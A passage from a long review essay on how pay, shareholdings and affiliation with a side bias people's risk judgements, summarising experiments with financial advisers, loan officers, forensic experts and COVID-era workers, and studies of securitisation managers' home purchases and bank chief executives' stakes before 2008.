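The affiliation effect can therefore occur without a share of the profits or a personal bond. Moore and colleagues think the advisers responded to being accountable to someone whose wishes were obvious. Two other, more ordinary explanations are possible. Advisers saw the client's figure before giving their own, and their figures tended to rise and fall with it, although the adviser's role still had an effect after the researchers allowed for this. Advisers may also have wanted their private answer to match what they had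 just said in public. The researchers concede this, but reply that working professionals probably feel the same pressure even more strongly. An engineer who has already certified a dam twice, for example, would contradict both earlier opinions by refusing to certify it again.

The second study can't rule out an effect of pay. Its 56 advisers were split between two sides and three pay schemes, with nine or ten people in each combination, and their answers varied widely. A rough calculation from that variation suggests that if performance pay had doubled the gap between the two sides, a comparison with the flat fee would have detected it only about half the time. The sums were also small. If the sale price rose by the full $7.8 million, a seller's adviser on performance pay would earn an extra $3.90. In the third study, the buyers and sellers, whose earnings depended on the price, were further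 apart than their flat-fee advisers. Money might explain this, but the buyers and sellers had also written the opening valuations and conducted the negotiation, and the researchers report no test of the difference.

Pay did affect what advisers told their clients. About half of those on a flat fee or performance pay endorsed the client's figure without changes, but only 17 percent of those hoping for future business did so. About 56 percent of those hoping for future business urged the client to move the figure further in the client's favour, compared with 28 percent of advisers on a flat fee and 34 percent on performance pay. These percentages are imprecise because each scheme had fewer than 20 advisers, but they suggest that the hope of repeat work can change what advisers report without visibly changing their private estimates.

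Moore and colleagues suggest why money might even change beliefs less than loyalty does. Someone who slants a report for a fee can tell themselves they did it for the money and has no need to believe the report, whereas someone who slants it unpaid lacks that excuse and may ease the discomfort by coming to believe it. If this is right, a large bonus would mainly lead people to slant reports knowingly, and a sense of belonging to a company would lead them to make sincere errors. The experiment was too small to test the idea.

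### Money without a client

To isolate the effect of money, Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, ran an experiment with no client, arguments or negotiation. The participants were 145 Oxford students, none of whom studied business, finance or economics. They looked at charts of past wheat prices and predicted a later price, which they could not influence. Some were "Farmers", who earned £1 for every £1,000 by which the later price exceeded £4,000. The others were "Bakers", who earned £1 for every £1,000 by which it fell short of £16,000. Everyone also received a bonus for accuracy, at first up to £1.

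Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than Bakers, on a scale £12,000 wide. That figure excludes 13 students who admitted afterwards that they had not always reported their best guess. The gap was £390 with them included. Cautious Farmers had a reason to predict low prices, because the accuracy bonus would then partly make up for their lower earnings if the price was low. Cautious Bakers had the opposite reason. Such hedging would shrink the gap, so it cannot explain it. The students most confident in their predictions were also the most biased, which suggests that they weren't simply naming the price they hoped for because the task seemed impossible.

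Raising the maximum accuracy bonus from £1 to £5 did not reduce the bias. This counts against Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, which implied that the bias would shrink to a fifth of its size. It fits Mayraz's model, in which the cost of errors makes no difference. When Mayraz halved the stakes, the bias was roughly half as large, as both theories predict, but only 26 students took part in those sessions, too few to rule out that it had stayed the same. The bias was larger for charts that students found harder to predict.

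Other researchers have had trouble finding the effect. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reviews the attempts. Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) could not replicate Mayraz's result and found apparent pessimism instead. Coutts (2019) found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks. Barron (2021) studied how people revise their estimate of the chance of winning a cash prize. Wishful thinkers would give more weight to good news than to bad, but Barron found no such imbalance. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) pooled earlier experiments and found that people tend to predict the outcome they want. They found no such tendency when people stated probabilities or how confident they were, which matters for professionals who have to put a number on a risk.

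Engelmann and colleagues noticed that nearly all these experiments offered people something to gain, while the examples that make wishful thinking seem plausible, such as illness and disaster, involve something to fear. In their first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern flash on a screen and said whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds a right tilt meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock to the wrist, and in others a left tilt did. Participants' answers did not affect the shock, so their best strategy was to report the tilt accurately. The researchers measured wishful thinking by how much more accurately people identified harmless patterns than threatening ones. A participant who correctly identified 75 percent of harmless patterns and 65 percent of threatening ones would score 10 points.

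Participants were less accurate when the pattern was threatening. The same happened in three online experiments with 1,054 people, where the threat was losing money the researchers had given them. The effect was larger when the pattern was harder to make out, which is consistent with Kunda's account of ambiguous evidence. In the fifth experiment, with 600 people, the researchers described the same kind of payments as losses to some and as gains to others. People showed wishful thinking with losses but not with gains, where they were if anything pessimistic.

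If this carries over to pay, the effect of a shareholding may depend on how its owner thinks of it. Employees who see their shares as a possible windfall, rather than as money they have already planned to spend on a house, might show no bias because they feel they have nothing to lose. This is a guess, because the participants were identifying patterns for a few pounds, and none had spent years earning the money they might lose.

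In one experiment, people could lose either 10 pence or £5 in each round. They said they were more anxious about the larger loss, but it did not significantly increase their wishful thinking. This is evidence against the idea that wishful thinking increases with the size of the possible loss, at least within that range.

The effect of rewarding accuracy depended on whether people could improve their judgements by working harder. In the first three experiments, the patterns vanished too quickly for extra effort to help. Raising the reward, in one case from 5 pence to £10, made people slower and, by their own account, more attentive, but did not reduce their wishful thinking. In the fourth, participants had up to 40 seconds to judge whether an array of 100 dots contained more red or more blue, and could count the dots. A larger reward reduced wishful thinking among those who worked harder and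 became more accurate. An accuracy bonus might therefore help a dam inspector only if the inspector can gather more evidence, for example by drilling another borehole.

### Seeing the commission first

The lawsuit experiments suggested that people's judgements are less biased if they make them before learning what they stand to gain. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy and colleagues also studied the order in which people learn their incentives and judge what is right. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, in *Cognitive Flexibility or Moral Commitment?* (2020), cite that experiment as evidence that the order affects how easily people can justify serving themselves. They then studied which order people would choose.

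Their participants advised a client on two products. Product A has a 60 percent chance of paying the client $2. Product B's chance of paying the same amount is either 80 or 40 percent, with both equally likely. The adviser sees one random draw from product B and learns which product carries a 15-cent commission. If the draw pays nothing, B is probably the bad version, and its overall chance of paying falls to 50 percent. If B carries the commission, an adviser who recommends it anyway gains 15 cents and costs the client an average of 20 cents.

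When the researchers set the order in which advisers received the information, those who learned about the commission first gave advice that was much more biased towards it. The order made no difference when the commission was on the product that was better for the client. Strategic reporting alone does not explain the effect of order, because an adviser who knowingly gave worse advice to earn 15 cents would do so in either order, given the same facts and commission. Advisers who already knew which recommendation would earn the commission seem to have found it easier to dismiss a bad draw as bad luck.

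Given a free choice, 58 percent of a general online sample and 48 percent of a sample of finance and law workers asked to see the commission first. About 40 percent still did so when they could earn money by looking at the product first. Only 13 percent did so when the researchers reduced what advisers could gain from distorting their beliefs, so curiosity might explain some of these choices, but not all. A separate group's forecasts of how the order would affect advice were about right on average.

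The researchers gave advisers their preferred order only three-quarters of the time, which let them separate the effect of the order from the kind of person who prefers it. Among advisers who asked to see the commission first, those who did see it first gave more self-serving advice than those who did not. The order therefore affected advisers even when they had chosen it themselves. This blurs the line between strategic reporting and motivated reasoning, since people may half-knowingly choose conditions that lead them to sincere but mistaken beliefs.

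In the laboratory, people judge better when they see the evidence before learning their stake, but assessors at work can rarely do this. An auditor knows who is paying before opening the accounts, and an employee who owns shares already knows about that stake. Someone else would have to remove the client's name before handing over the evidence, which is hard to do for a dam because its details would probably identify it.

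### From a few dollars to a career

Economists often object that people make mistakes in experiments because little depends on their answers. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where the researchers could afford to offer a large reward. Some students could earn up to $1.30 for correct answers and others up to $130, which was more than their typical monthly income. In one problem, 1 percent of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and the test detects 80 percent of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6 percent of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has about an 8 percent chance of having cancer, but people tend to guess far too high because they overlook how rare the disease is.

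The students who could earn $130 spent about 40 percent longer on the problems but made almost as many errors. Performance clearly improved on only one of six kinds of task, trick questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Even with a month's income at stake, between 40 and 90 percent of answers were wrong, depending on the task. A panel of 68 economists and students with training in the field had predicted that performance would improve by a quarter when the reward rose from $1.30 to $130.

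People with a fortune at stake may therefore still reason badly about what threatens it. But these students earned money for correct answers, whatever those were, so the experiment does not show how a month's income would affect the judgement of people who wanted a particular answer. The students also worked alone on unfamiliar puzzles, whereas a company with billions at risk can hire statisticians who know how to solve the cancer problem.

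In the experiments that did reward a particular answer, the sums were tiny. In the company sale, an adviser on performance pay could gain at most $15 from the price. A safety researcher with $2 million in shares has more than 100,000 times as much at stake, but the results cannot simply be scaled up. If the bias in the wheat experiment grew in proportion to the stake, as Mayraz's formula implies, a stake a hundred times larger would put Farmers and Bakers £45,200 apart on a scale only £12,000 wide. The bias must either level off or depend on how large the stake is compared with what a person already owns. No experiment has used stakes anywhere near large enough to show which.

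Careers also last longer than experiments. An affiliation effect that appears in less than an hour could grow stronger over years of hearing the company's arguments and making friends who believe them. The little evidence on duration does not show this. In one semester, Spamann's students learned their roles five days ahead and were, if anything, less biased than those who had 30 minutes or less. But they had also read more of the court's reasoning, so the groups are not closely comparable. A long career also brings feedback, but Babcock and colleagues doubt that it helps much, since a lawyer who keeps losing can blame unfair judges.

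Professionals who badly misjudge a risk can lose their licence, reputation or liberty, but Moore and colleagues' participants faced none of these losses. Critics have argued that the threat of lawsuits is enough to keep auditors honest. Moore and colleagues reply that a client's displeasure is immediate and certain, while punishment is remote and unlikely. They add that penalties for fraud cannot deter a bias that people do not know they have. Experiments with loan officers come closer to professional conditions, because the participants assess credit for a living.

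Random assignment also removes self-selection, which matters in real careers. Nobody in these experiments chose their side, turned down a job because the work seemed dangerous, or resigned. In a real company, an affiliation effect acts on people who may have thought the product fairly safe before they joined. The experiments show that being assigned a side can by itself shift private judgement, so some of the difference between insiders and outsiders plausibly arises after hiring, but they don't show how much.

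## Experiments with people who judge risk at work

Banks rely on loan officers to judge which borrowers will repay. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (2015), Cole, Kanz and Klapper tested how the form of loan officers' pay affects how they assess and approve loans.

Cole and colleagues recruited 206 officers from commercial banks in India. The median officer was 35, worked for a state-owned bank and had ten years' experience. The officers reviewed real applications for unsecured business loans of $3,000 to $10,000, which a large lender had already processed. The researchers therefore knew which borrowers had later fallen behind, but the officers saw only what the lender had known at the time. Each session covered six files: four loans in good standing, one that had gone bad, and one application that the lender had turned down. The officers were not told about this mix, which matched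 what officers had said they saw at work. They took part in up to 15 sessions each and made 14,675 decisions in all.

The researchers randomly assigned a pay scheme to each session. The baseline scheme paid a little for approving a good loan and half as much for declining any loan. The penalty scheme paid more for approving a good loan and took money away for approving a bad one. The volume scheme paid the same for every approval. The table shows what officers earned per file, in rupees, and what they did when they were paid immediately and had no money of their own to lose.

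| Scheme | Approves a good loan | Approves a bad loan | Declines | Files approved | Bad loans declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 | 72 percent | 28 percent |
| Penalty | 50 | −100 | 0 | 69 percent | 39 percent |
| Volume | 20 | 20 | 0 | 84 percent | 19 percent |

The researchers made the payments large enough to matter to the officers, with a session paying on average about one and a half times the median officer's hourly wage of 125 rupees ($2.50).

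The schemes differ greatly in how much they reward an officer for finding out which loans are bad. Under the baseline scheme, an officer who knew how every loan would turn out would earn about 3 rupees more per file than one who approved every file. The difference would be about 33 rupees under the penalty scheme and zero under the volume scheme. These figures count the application the lender refused as a bad loan. Officers on the penalty scheme read about 0.4 more sections per file, on top of an average of about five.

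Under volume pay, officers had no financial reason to read anything or to refuse anyone. They nevertheless read about as much as they did under the baseline scheme, and they turned down 16 percent of applications. Cole and colleagues suggest that the officers were thinking of their careers or reputations, even in an experiment. Still, volume pay raised approvals by about 8 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for differences between officers, loans and session weeks.

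The main benefit of the penalty scheme was that officers caught more bad loans. In one analysis, they were 11 percentage points less likely to approve a bad loan than under the baseline scheme. In a stricter analysis, which compared decisions by the same officer and decisions on the same loan across schemes, the difference was 6 points, which could be due to chance. Approved loans earned the lender about $150 to $175 more each under the penalty scheme.

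### Did volume pay change what the officers believed?

Volume pay gave officers a reason to approve loans regardless of what they thought of them. To get closer to officers' private estimates, the researchers also asked them to rate each applicant on 15 criteria. The ratings produced a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer loans. Officers earned nothing for the ratings, which did not bind their decisions, and the researchers reminded them that the staff running the sessions would never review the ratings.

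Cole and colleagues give different figures for how much volume pay inflated these ratings. In the version that the *Journal of Finance* accepted, the introduction puts it at as much as 0.3 standard deviations and the results section at as much as 0.16. The results table supports the lower figure. Volume pay raised the overall rating by 0.145 standard deviations and the rating for business and financial risk by 0.157. One standard deviation was about 16 points, so the overall rating rose by a little over 2 points out of 100.

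The researchers offer three explanations for the increase:

- Officers may have searched less and so found fewer warning signs. But they did not read significantly fewer sections under volume pay, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a meaningful drop.
- They may have worried about looking foolish if they approved a loan they had rated badly, and raised the rating to match the decision. That would be strategic reporting, and the researchers say they cannot exclude it.
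- They may have disliked the thought that they were approving poor loans and persuaded themselves that the loans were better. That would be motivated reasoning.

Volume pay may have barely inflated the officers' ratings. When the researchers compared each officer's ratings under different schemes and allowed for differences between loans, the effect of volume pay on the overall rating shrank to 0.006 standard deviations, about a tenth of a point. Because the schemes were assigned at random, both analyses estimate the same effect, but this one is about twice as precise. It makes an increase of more than about 1.3 points unlikely. The effect on approvals hardly changed. The comparison could miss some inflation if officers carried their scoring habits from one scheme to the next. Overall, the experiment is good evidence that volume pay changes what professionals approve, but only weak evidence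 that it changes what they believe. This is roughly what agency theory predicts.

The experiment also gives some idea of how much selection could matter. Behaviour varied more between officers than between pay schemes. An officer at the 75th percentile for effort read about 45 percent more sections than one at the 25th, while the penalty scheme increased the number read by about 8 percent. Among the officers who took personality tests, optimists rated loans as safer. A bank that mostly hired or promoted optimists could therefore rate its loans as safer even without a bonus scheme.

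### Paying later, and giving officers something to lose

Regulators have often tried to make lenders more careful by delaying their bonuses. To test the effect of this delay, Cole and colleagues paid some officers 90 days after the session, without changing the amount they paid for each decision.

The delay removed the extra effort that the penalty scheme produced. In sessions where officers had to pay for access to most of the file, those on immediate penalty pay read about 0.25 to 0.35 more sections than those on the baseline scheme. Those who had to wait for their penalty pay read no more than the baseline group. People may value a delayed bonus less because they need the money now, or because they doubt they will still work for the same employer when it is paid.

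Delaying the bonus may also have reduced the harm from volume pay. Officers who had to wait for a volume bonus still approved far more loans than the baseline group, but each approved loan earned the lender $55 less than under the baseline scheme, compared with $166 less when officers received the bonus immediately. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the most likely reason is that delay weakens an incentive and therefore its effect. Officers received the delayed volume bonus in full even if the loan had failed, so the experiment did not test the arrangement that reformers usually want, in which bankers lose a delayed bonus if their loans go bad. The paper also does not report whether the delay changed the officers' own ratings of risk.

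Normally, an officer whose penalties in a session exceeded the rewards earned no bonus but owed nothing. In a separate treatment, covering 163 sessions, the researchers gave the officer 200 rupees at the start and deducted any overall loss from that money. It was exactly enough to cover the worst possible result, which was approving both bad loans and none of the good ones. Cole and colleagues compare this arrangement to giving the officer equity in the loan.

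Officers with money to lose read somewhat more and approved about 3 percentage points fewer loans, but either difference could be due to chance. The lender's profits did not detectably change. Other officers had, on average, rated the loans this group approved as slightly worse, which surprised the researchers. This gives little support to the idea that ownership sharpens judgement, even though these officers could act on whatever they found. But 200 rupees was less than two hours' pay, and outside the experiment a loan officer who approves bad loans can lose their job.

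### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

Courts in the United States can keep some sex offenders confined after their sentences end if they seem likely to reoffend. Each side may bring in a psychologist or psychiatrist to assess that risk. *When experts disagreed, who was correct?* (Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2012) describes earlier research on such cases, in which the state's experts gave offenders much higher psychopathy scores than the defence's experts did. Selection could explain the difference, because lawyers can hire experts whose past scores suit them.

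To remove that possibility, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders and deceived them about which side wanted the scores. According to *Bias in the courtroom* (Barney, 2013), a University of Virginia news release, the researchers offered experienced practitioners a free two-day workshop on the tests used in such cases. In return, the 118 who attended agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large number of offenders. When they came back some weeks later, each met a real lawyer, who led half of them to believe they were working for the prosecution and the other half for the defence. Everyone then received the same four files.

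The experts scored each offender on two scales. For the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R, the expert judges the offender's character, including whether the person is "glib" or superficially charming. The Static-99R score is mostly a sum of points for recorded facts, such as the offender's age and previous convictions. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. Barney reports that opposing experts' scores often differed by more than the tests' usual margin of error, and that for most opposing pairs the difference was too large to put down to chance.

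The side affected scores more on the PCL-R than on the Static-99R. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side* (2013), a blog post about the study, reports that the gap on the Static-99R was statistically significant for only one of the four offenders, and that the researchers discarded the data of four participants who had suspected a trick. The difference between the scales fits Kunda's account, since the PCL-R leaves more room for interpretation. An expert can find reasons to call the same man charming or merely polite, but two experts counting his convictions for the Static-99R should get the same number unless they disagree about what to count.

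Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, a magazine article about the research, gives 30 as the usual cutoff for dangerousness on the PCL-R, so a six-point gap could put the same offender on either side of it. But courts also hear other evidence, and nobody knows how often the gap changes a verdict.

The experts were randomly assigned to a side and all had the same files, so neither selection nor a difference in the evidence can explain the result. Barney attributes the bias to the experts' pay, but the researchers varied the side and not the fee, so this mainly tests the affiliation effect. Money may still have played a part, because the experts thought the agency had many more files to review and may have hoped for more work. The experiment also had no group working for a neutral party, so it cannot show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both.

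It is less clear whether the experts believed their scores. The researchers did not go on to ask them for private answers with a reward for accuracy, as Moore and colleagues did with their advisers. The experts' later comments suggest that they were sincere. Pacific Standard reports that after the researchers sent them their scores to compare with others', they still thought other people were the biased ones. Those in public jobs suspected private practitioners, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected the experienced. But few people would admit to slanting a score, so this evidence is only suggestive.

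### A bank that changed its pay

The loan officers and forensic experts faced realistic files, but their decisions did not affect any borrower or offender. Economists can seldom vary people's pay in their real jobs, although one team did so with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. More often they wait for an employer to change its pay scheme. In *Do Loan Officer Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (2012), Sumit Agarwal and Itzhak Ben-David studied such a change at a US bank. According to Cole and colleagues, the study found that volume incentives led officers to take more risk and that the bank's loans then performed worse.

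The US result supports the Indian experiment on its weakest point, which was whether the effect would hold in real lending. The US officers were doing their actual jobs with the bank's real money, and paying them by loan volume still pushed them towards riskier loans. The result also suggests that officers' concern for their careers, which the experiment could only partly reproduce, is not enough to cancel the effect.

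Bank records are less useful for telling the four routes apart because, as Cole and colleagues point out, data on lending, interest and losses often fit several explanations. A rise in defaults after a switch to volume pay could reflect any of the four, including selection, since cautious officers may leave and good salespeople may apply. In the experiment, researchers randomly assigned the same officers to different schemes, so selection could not produce the difference in approvals. A bank deciding how to pay its staff may need to know only the combined effect, but anyone trying to correct it needs to know which routes are responsible, because training cautious officers does no good if they have left.

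### Workers who will face the danger themselves

Loan officers who misjudge a loan lose the bank's money, whereas two studies from the COVID-19 pandemic looked at people judging a danger to their own health.

In *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk*, Orhun, Cohn and Raymond (2024) surveyed people who were working from home and had to return to the workplace by a date they had not chosen. Some people answered the survey much closer to their return date than others. Those nearer to returning were more optimistic about how much going back would add to their risk of infection and about how ill they would become if they caught the virus.

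The survey covered more than 3,800 people, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Workers returning to the office become more optimistic about COVID-19 safety* (2022). Views of working from home moved the other way, with people about to return rating it riskier than people with longer to wait did. The shift was greater among those over 60 or with underlying medical conditions, who had most to fear from the virus. The researchers found no such differences by education, income, political beliefs or general dislike of risk.

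Return dates were not random, so other explanations are possible. Employers with safer buildings may have called staff back sooner, or employers may have told staff about new ventilation and masks as the date approached. Either would give people good reason to think the workplace safer, but would not easily explain why the same people came to see their homes as riskier or to expect a milder illness if infected. The larger shift among vulnerable people fits the prediction that a bigger stake produces a bigger distortion, but they may also have started with higher estimates that had further to fall.

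These workers had little to gain by giving the researchers a low estimate of the risk, so strategic reporting is an unlikely explanation. They also could not easily avoid the danger, and in Brunnermeier and Parker's theory optimism is most attractive when it changes few decisions. In Akerlof and Dickens's model, workers revise their estimate of the risk after taking the job, whereas these workers revised theirs earlier, before they faced the danger.

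Islam (2021), in *Motivated Risk Assessments*, studied people who could choose whether to take the risk. During the pandemic, 434 participants received a café voucher, randomly set at €10 or €1.50. Islam asked them repeatedly how risky they thought a café visit was. Compared with people who had the smaller voucher, those with the larger one went to cafés more often and lowered their estimates of the risk. Their estimates fell before the visit, so the drop was not a reasonable conclusion from having gone and stayed healthy.

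Of the five studies, this one comes closest to isolating a change in belief. The random draw rules out selection. The result held whether or not Islam paid people for their risk estimates, so they were probably not just saying what justified their plans. Islam also found no evidence that they had gathered extra information or planned to go at quieter times. The voucher's value was unrelated to how dangerous a café was, so it gave them no good reason to revise their estimates.

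Participants also misremembered their earlier estimates. When Islam asked about them, those with the larger voucher recalled their estimates as lower than they had been, relative to the other group. Someone who makes this error may not notice that they have changed their mind. Over a career, it could let an assessor's standards slip gradually without the assessor noticing.

Hoffart and Scheibehenne's participants had, if anything, judged a vaccine trial more dangerous when it paid more, but they were judging an offer to strangers. Islam's participants held the voucher themselves and could benefit from it only by going to the café. A professional's bonus or shares are more like the voucher. But the café visitors would suffer much of the harm from a mistake themselves, which gave them a reason to be careful that a lender or a dam inspector often lacks.

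## Finance: what bankers did with their own money and how raters were paid

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks bought home loans, pooled them and sold investors claims on the repayments, a business known as securitisation. Many of these claims lost most of their value when house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying. Emails disclosed in later lawsuits showed that people who had put such securities together called them garbage, which could mean that Wall Street saw the crash coming and kept selling. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this possibility by examining what people in the business did with their own homes.

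A home is a large part of most people's wealth, even for well-paid bankers. A manager who expected a crash had good reason to sell, or at least to stop buying, and would not have lost a bonus by doing so. The researchers thought managers' housing decisions were a better guide to their beliefs than their shares in the employer, which people may keep out of loyalty.

The sample consisted of 400 managers from the registration list for the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most were vice presidents, senior vice presidents or managing directors who traded and valued mortgage securities. The sample deliberately included extra people from firms at the centre of the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide. Public records showed which properties each person had owned, when they bought and sold them, and often the price and the mortgage.

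The researchers compared the managers with two other groups of 400. One was equity analysts, who study companies' shares, excluding those who covered homebuilders. These analysts worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, so comparing them with the managers helps to separate views about housing from the effects of working in finance. The other group was lawyers who did not specialise in property, matched to the managers by age and place of work.

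House prices across 20 large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell more than 30 percent by the end of 2011. The table shows how the three groups fared. Its first two rows give the number of transactions per 100 homeowners in 2005, near the peak.

| | Securitisation managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Bought an extra home or moved to a dearer one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
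| Return on homes and cash, 2000 to 2010 | 32.8 percent | 34.9 percent | 35.7 percent |
| Return if they had kept their original homes and never traded | 36.6 percent | 36.9 percent | 37.7 percent |

The managers did not sell early. In 2005 they made about 7 more home purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts did, after adjusting for age and for whether people already owned several homes, a gap too large to be due to chance. The difference between the managers and the lawyers could be due to chance. Buying and selling homes lowered the managers' return by 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts', after adjusting for age. This calculation assumes that everyone had enough cash to buy without borrowing, so it probably understates the harm to people with mortgages.

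The gap between the managers' and analysts' purchases was widest where the bubble was largest. In Southern California in 2004 and 2005, the managers made about 22 more purchases a year per 100 homeowners than the analysts did, compared with 5 or 6 more around New York. The Southern California comparison involves only 52 people.

It seems unlikely that the managers foresaw the crash but bought nicer houses anyway because they had large bonuses. Their average income, as stated on mortgage applications, was 37 percent higher in the boom than in the years before it, but someone who expected a crash would also have expected the bonuses to stop, and would have spent cautiously. The managers who bought during the boom paid 3.4 times their income on average, against 3.2 times before it, and the other groups' figures changed in much the same way. The managers also did not leave more of the risk to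 their lenders. They typically borrowed about 80 percent of the price throughout, and were no more likely than the analysts to buy in states where a lender cannot easily pursue a defaulting borrower for other assets.

Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments, so some may have bet against housing in ways that property records do not show, though they point out that such bets were difficult and expensive. A more serious limit is that the managers were not themselves subprime borrowers, the people with poor credit whose loans went into many of the securities. A trader could believe that house prices in general would keep rising and still know that one pool was full of loans to people who could not repay. The home purchases are good evidence that the managers did not foresee a general crash, but they do not rule out strategic reporting about individual deals, which the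 emails suggest.

### Did pay cause the optimism?

Of the 400 managers, 161 worked for firms that created and sold the securities, and 239 worked for investors who bought them. Trading their own homes lowered returns by 7.2 percentage points for managers on the selling side and by 1.6 for those on the buying side. This difference would be expected if income from selling mortgage securities makes people optimistic about housing. Managers whose employers' shares fell furthest in the crisis also lost more from trading homes than those whose employers did best, 7.7 points against 1.3. Bénabou's model, in which denial spreads among colleagues, would produce that pattern.

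Selection would produce the same result. Someone who thinks property is a safe investment is more likely to take a job selling mortgage securities, and a firm that hires many such people is more likely to acquire a lot of bad loans. The researchers had no data on how each manager's bonus worked, and they say their tests cannot show why the managers were unaware of the danger. Even a careful, impartial person who knew everything the managers knew might not have spotted the bubble.

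In a preliminary draft of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that property lawyers did better with their own homes than securitisation managers did. The lawyers knew the housing market but did not earn their living from mortgage securities, so the result suggests that somebody could have recognised the bubble. However, property lawyers also get more work in a boom, so they were not disinterested, and the comparison does not appear in the published article.

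Volume pay clearly changed the Indian loan officers' approvals, but its effect on their risk ratings was doubtful. This result and the home purchases make it hard to attribute the managers' optimism mainly to their bonuses. The bonuses may still have contributed to it over several years, an effect that an experiment lasting a few sessions would miss.

### What bank chiefs lost, and what they had already taken out

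Chief executives had far more at stake than these managers and much more power over what their banks did, so if owning shares improves judgement, it should have improved theirs. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) tested whether banks did better in the crisis if their chiefs had more to lose. They studied 95 large American banks whose chiefs' holdings at the end of 2006 were public. The median chief held shares and options worth $35.6 million, about eight times a year's pay.

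The researchers measured each bank chief executive's stake by how much the executive would gain if the bank's share price rose by 1 percent. The median was about $500,000. Banks whose chiefs had larger stakes did worse. A stake one standard deviation larger, or nearly five times as large, went with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. It also went with a return on equity, the profit per dollar of shareholders' money, about 10 points lower. After allowing for other differences between banks, the researchers found that neither large cash bonuses nor a heavy reliance on options predicted worse returns.

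More than three-quarters of the bank chief executives reported no sales of their existing shares in 2007 and 2008, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no record of any of them using financial contracts to protect against a fall in the share price. The average chief executive lost $31.5 million on shares, and the median lost about $5 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the chief executives took risks they thought would benefit shareholders and were surprised when they did not.

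The link between chief executives' stakes and poor returns may not mean that the stakes caused the risk-taking. A bank that grew quickly through risky lending before 2007 would have had a high share price, which would have made its chief executive's stake more valuable. The researchers allowed for the bank's size and its share return in 2006, but that may not remove the problem. When they measured the stake as a percentage of the bank instead of in dollars, its link with share returns was too weak to rule out chance.

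Even if the link is causal, it does not show that large shareholders misjudged the danger. Agency theory predicts that a chief executive who served shareholders faithfully might accept a risk whose losses would fall partly on depositors, other lenders and taxpayers. The chief executives also kept shares and options they were free to sell, which is stronger evidence that they misjudged the danger.

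Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, dispute how much we can infer from those final losses. They studied the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers, investment banks that collapsed in 2008. Commentators had often cited these two banks to argue that pay could not have encouraged recklessness, because the people in charge lost fortunes. Lehman's chief held shares worth $931 million at their peak, which ended up almost worthless. Bebchuk and colleagues added up what the executives had taken out since 2000. The amounts in the table are in 2009 dollars.

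| Top five executives, 2000 to 2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from selling shares and options | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value of what they still held after the collapse | $29 million | Nothing |
| Total | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
| Value of their holdings at the start | $798 million | $601 million |
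| Net gain | $664 million | $413 million |

Neither bank took back any bonuses when the profits they were based on disappeared. People who held the banks' shares throughout the same years lost most of their money. Individual executives' results differed widely, however. By the same method, Lehman's chief had a net gain of about $222 million, but Bear Stearns's chief gained only about $28 million, because he started with $360 million in shares and kept most of them until the end.

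The two teams agree more than their conclusions suggest. Fahlenbrach and Stulz find large losses because they start counting at the end of 2006, near the top of the market, whereas Bebchuk and colleagues start in 2000 and find gains. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not foresee the collapse, because executives who had foreseen it would have sold everything they could in 2007. They argue instead that in earlier years the executives could profit from a strategy that made disaster more likely at some unknown date.

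A made-up example shows how someone could see such a danger clearly and still lose a fortune. Suppose a risky strategy brings an executive an extra $20 million a year in bonuses and share sales. Each year it also has a 10 percent chance of destroying the bank and wiping out $100 million of shares that the executive still owns. The average loss is $10 million a year, so the strategy leaves the executive $10 million a year ahead on average. If the bank collapses at the end of the eighth year, the executive loses $100 million but has already collected an extra $160 million. Someone who read only about the $100 million loss would think the executive had foolishly believed in the bank until it collapsed.

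The example doesn't explain why the executive would keep $100 million in shares that could be sold at any time. They might expect the price to rise enough to make up for the danger, or they might think the danger is much smaller than 10 percent. Regular selling wouldn't clearly show what they believe either, because people whose wealth is mostly in one company have good reason to diversify even if they think the company is sound.

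*The Wages of Failure* covers ten people at two banks that are famous because they failed. It shows that the executives had a reason to take excessive risks but, as Bebchuk and colleagues say, it does not show that this reason influenced them. The executives may have been reckless because they were optimistic, in which case they would have made the same decisions under a different pay scheme. The two studies do establish that a very large stake, together with the power to sell it and to change the bank's course, did not reliably lead bank chiefs to see a rare disaster coming.

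### When a low estimate saves the employer money

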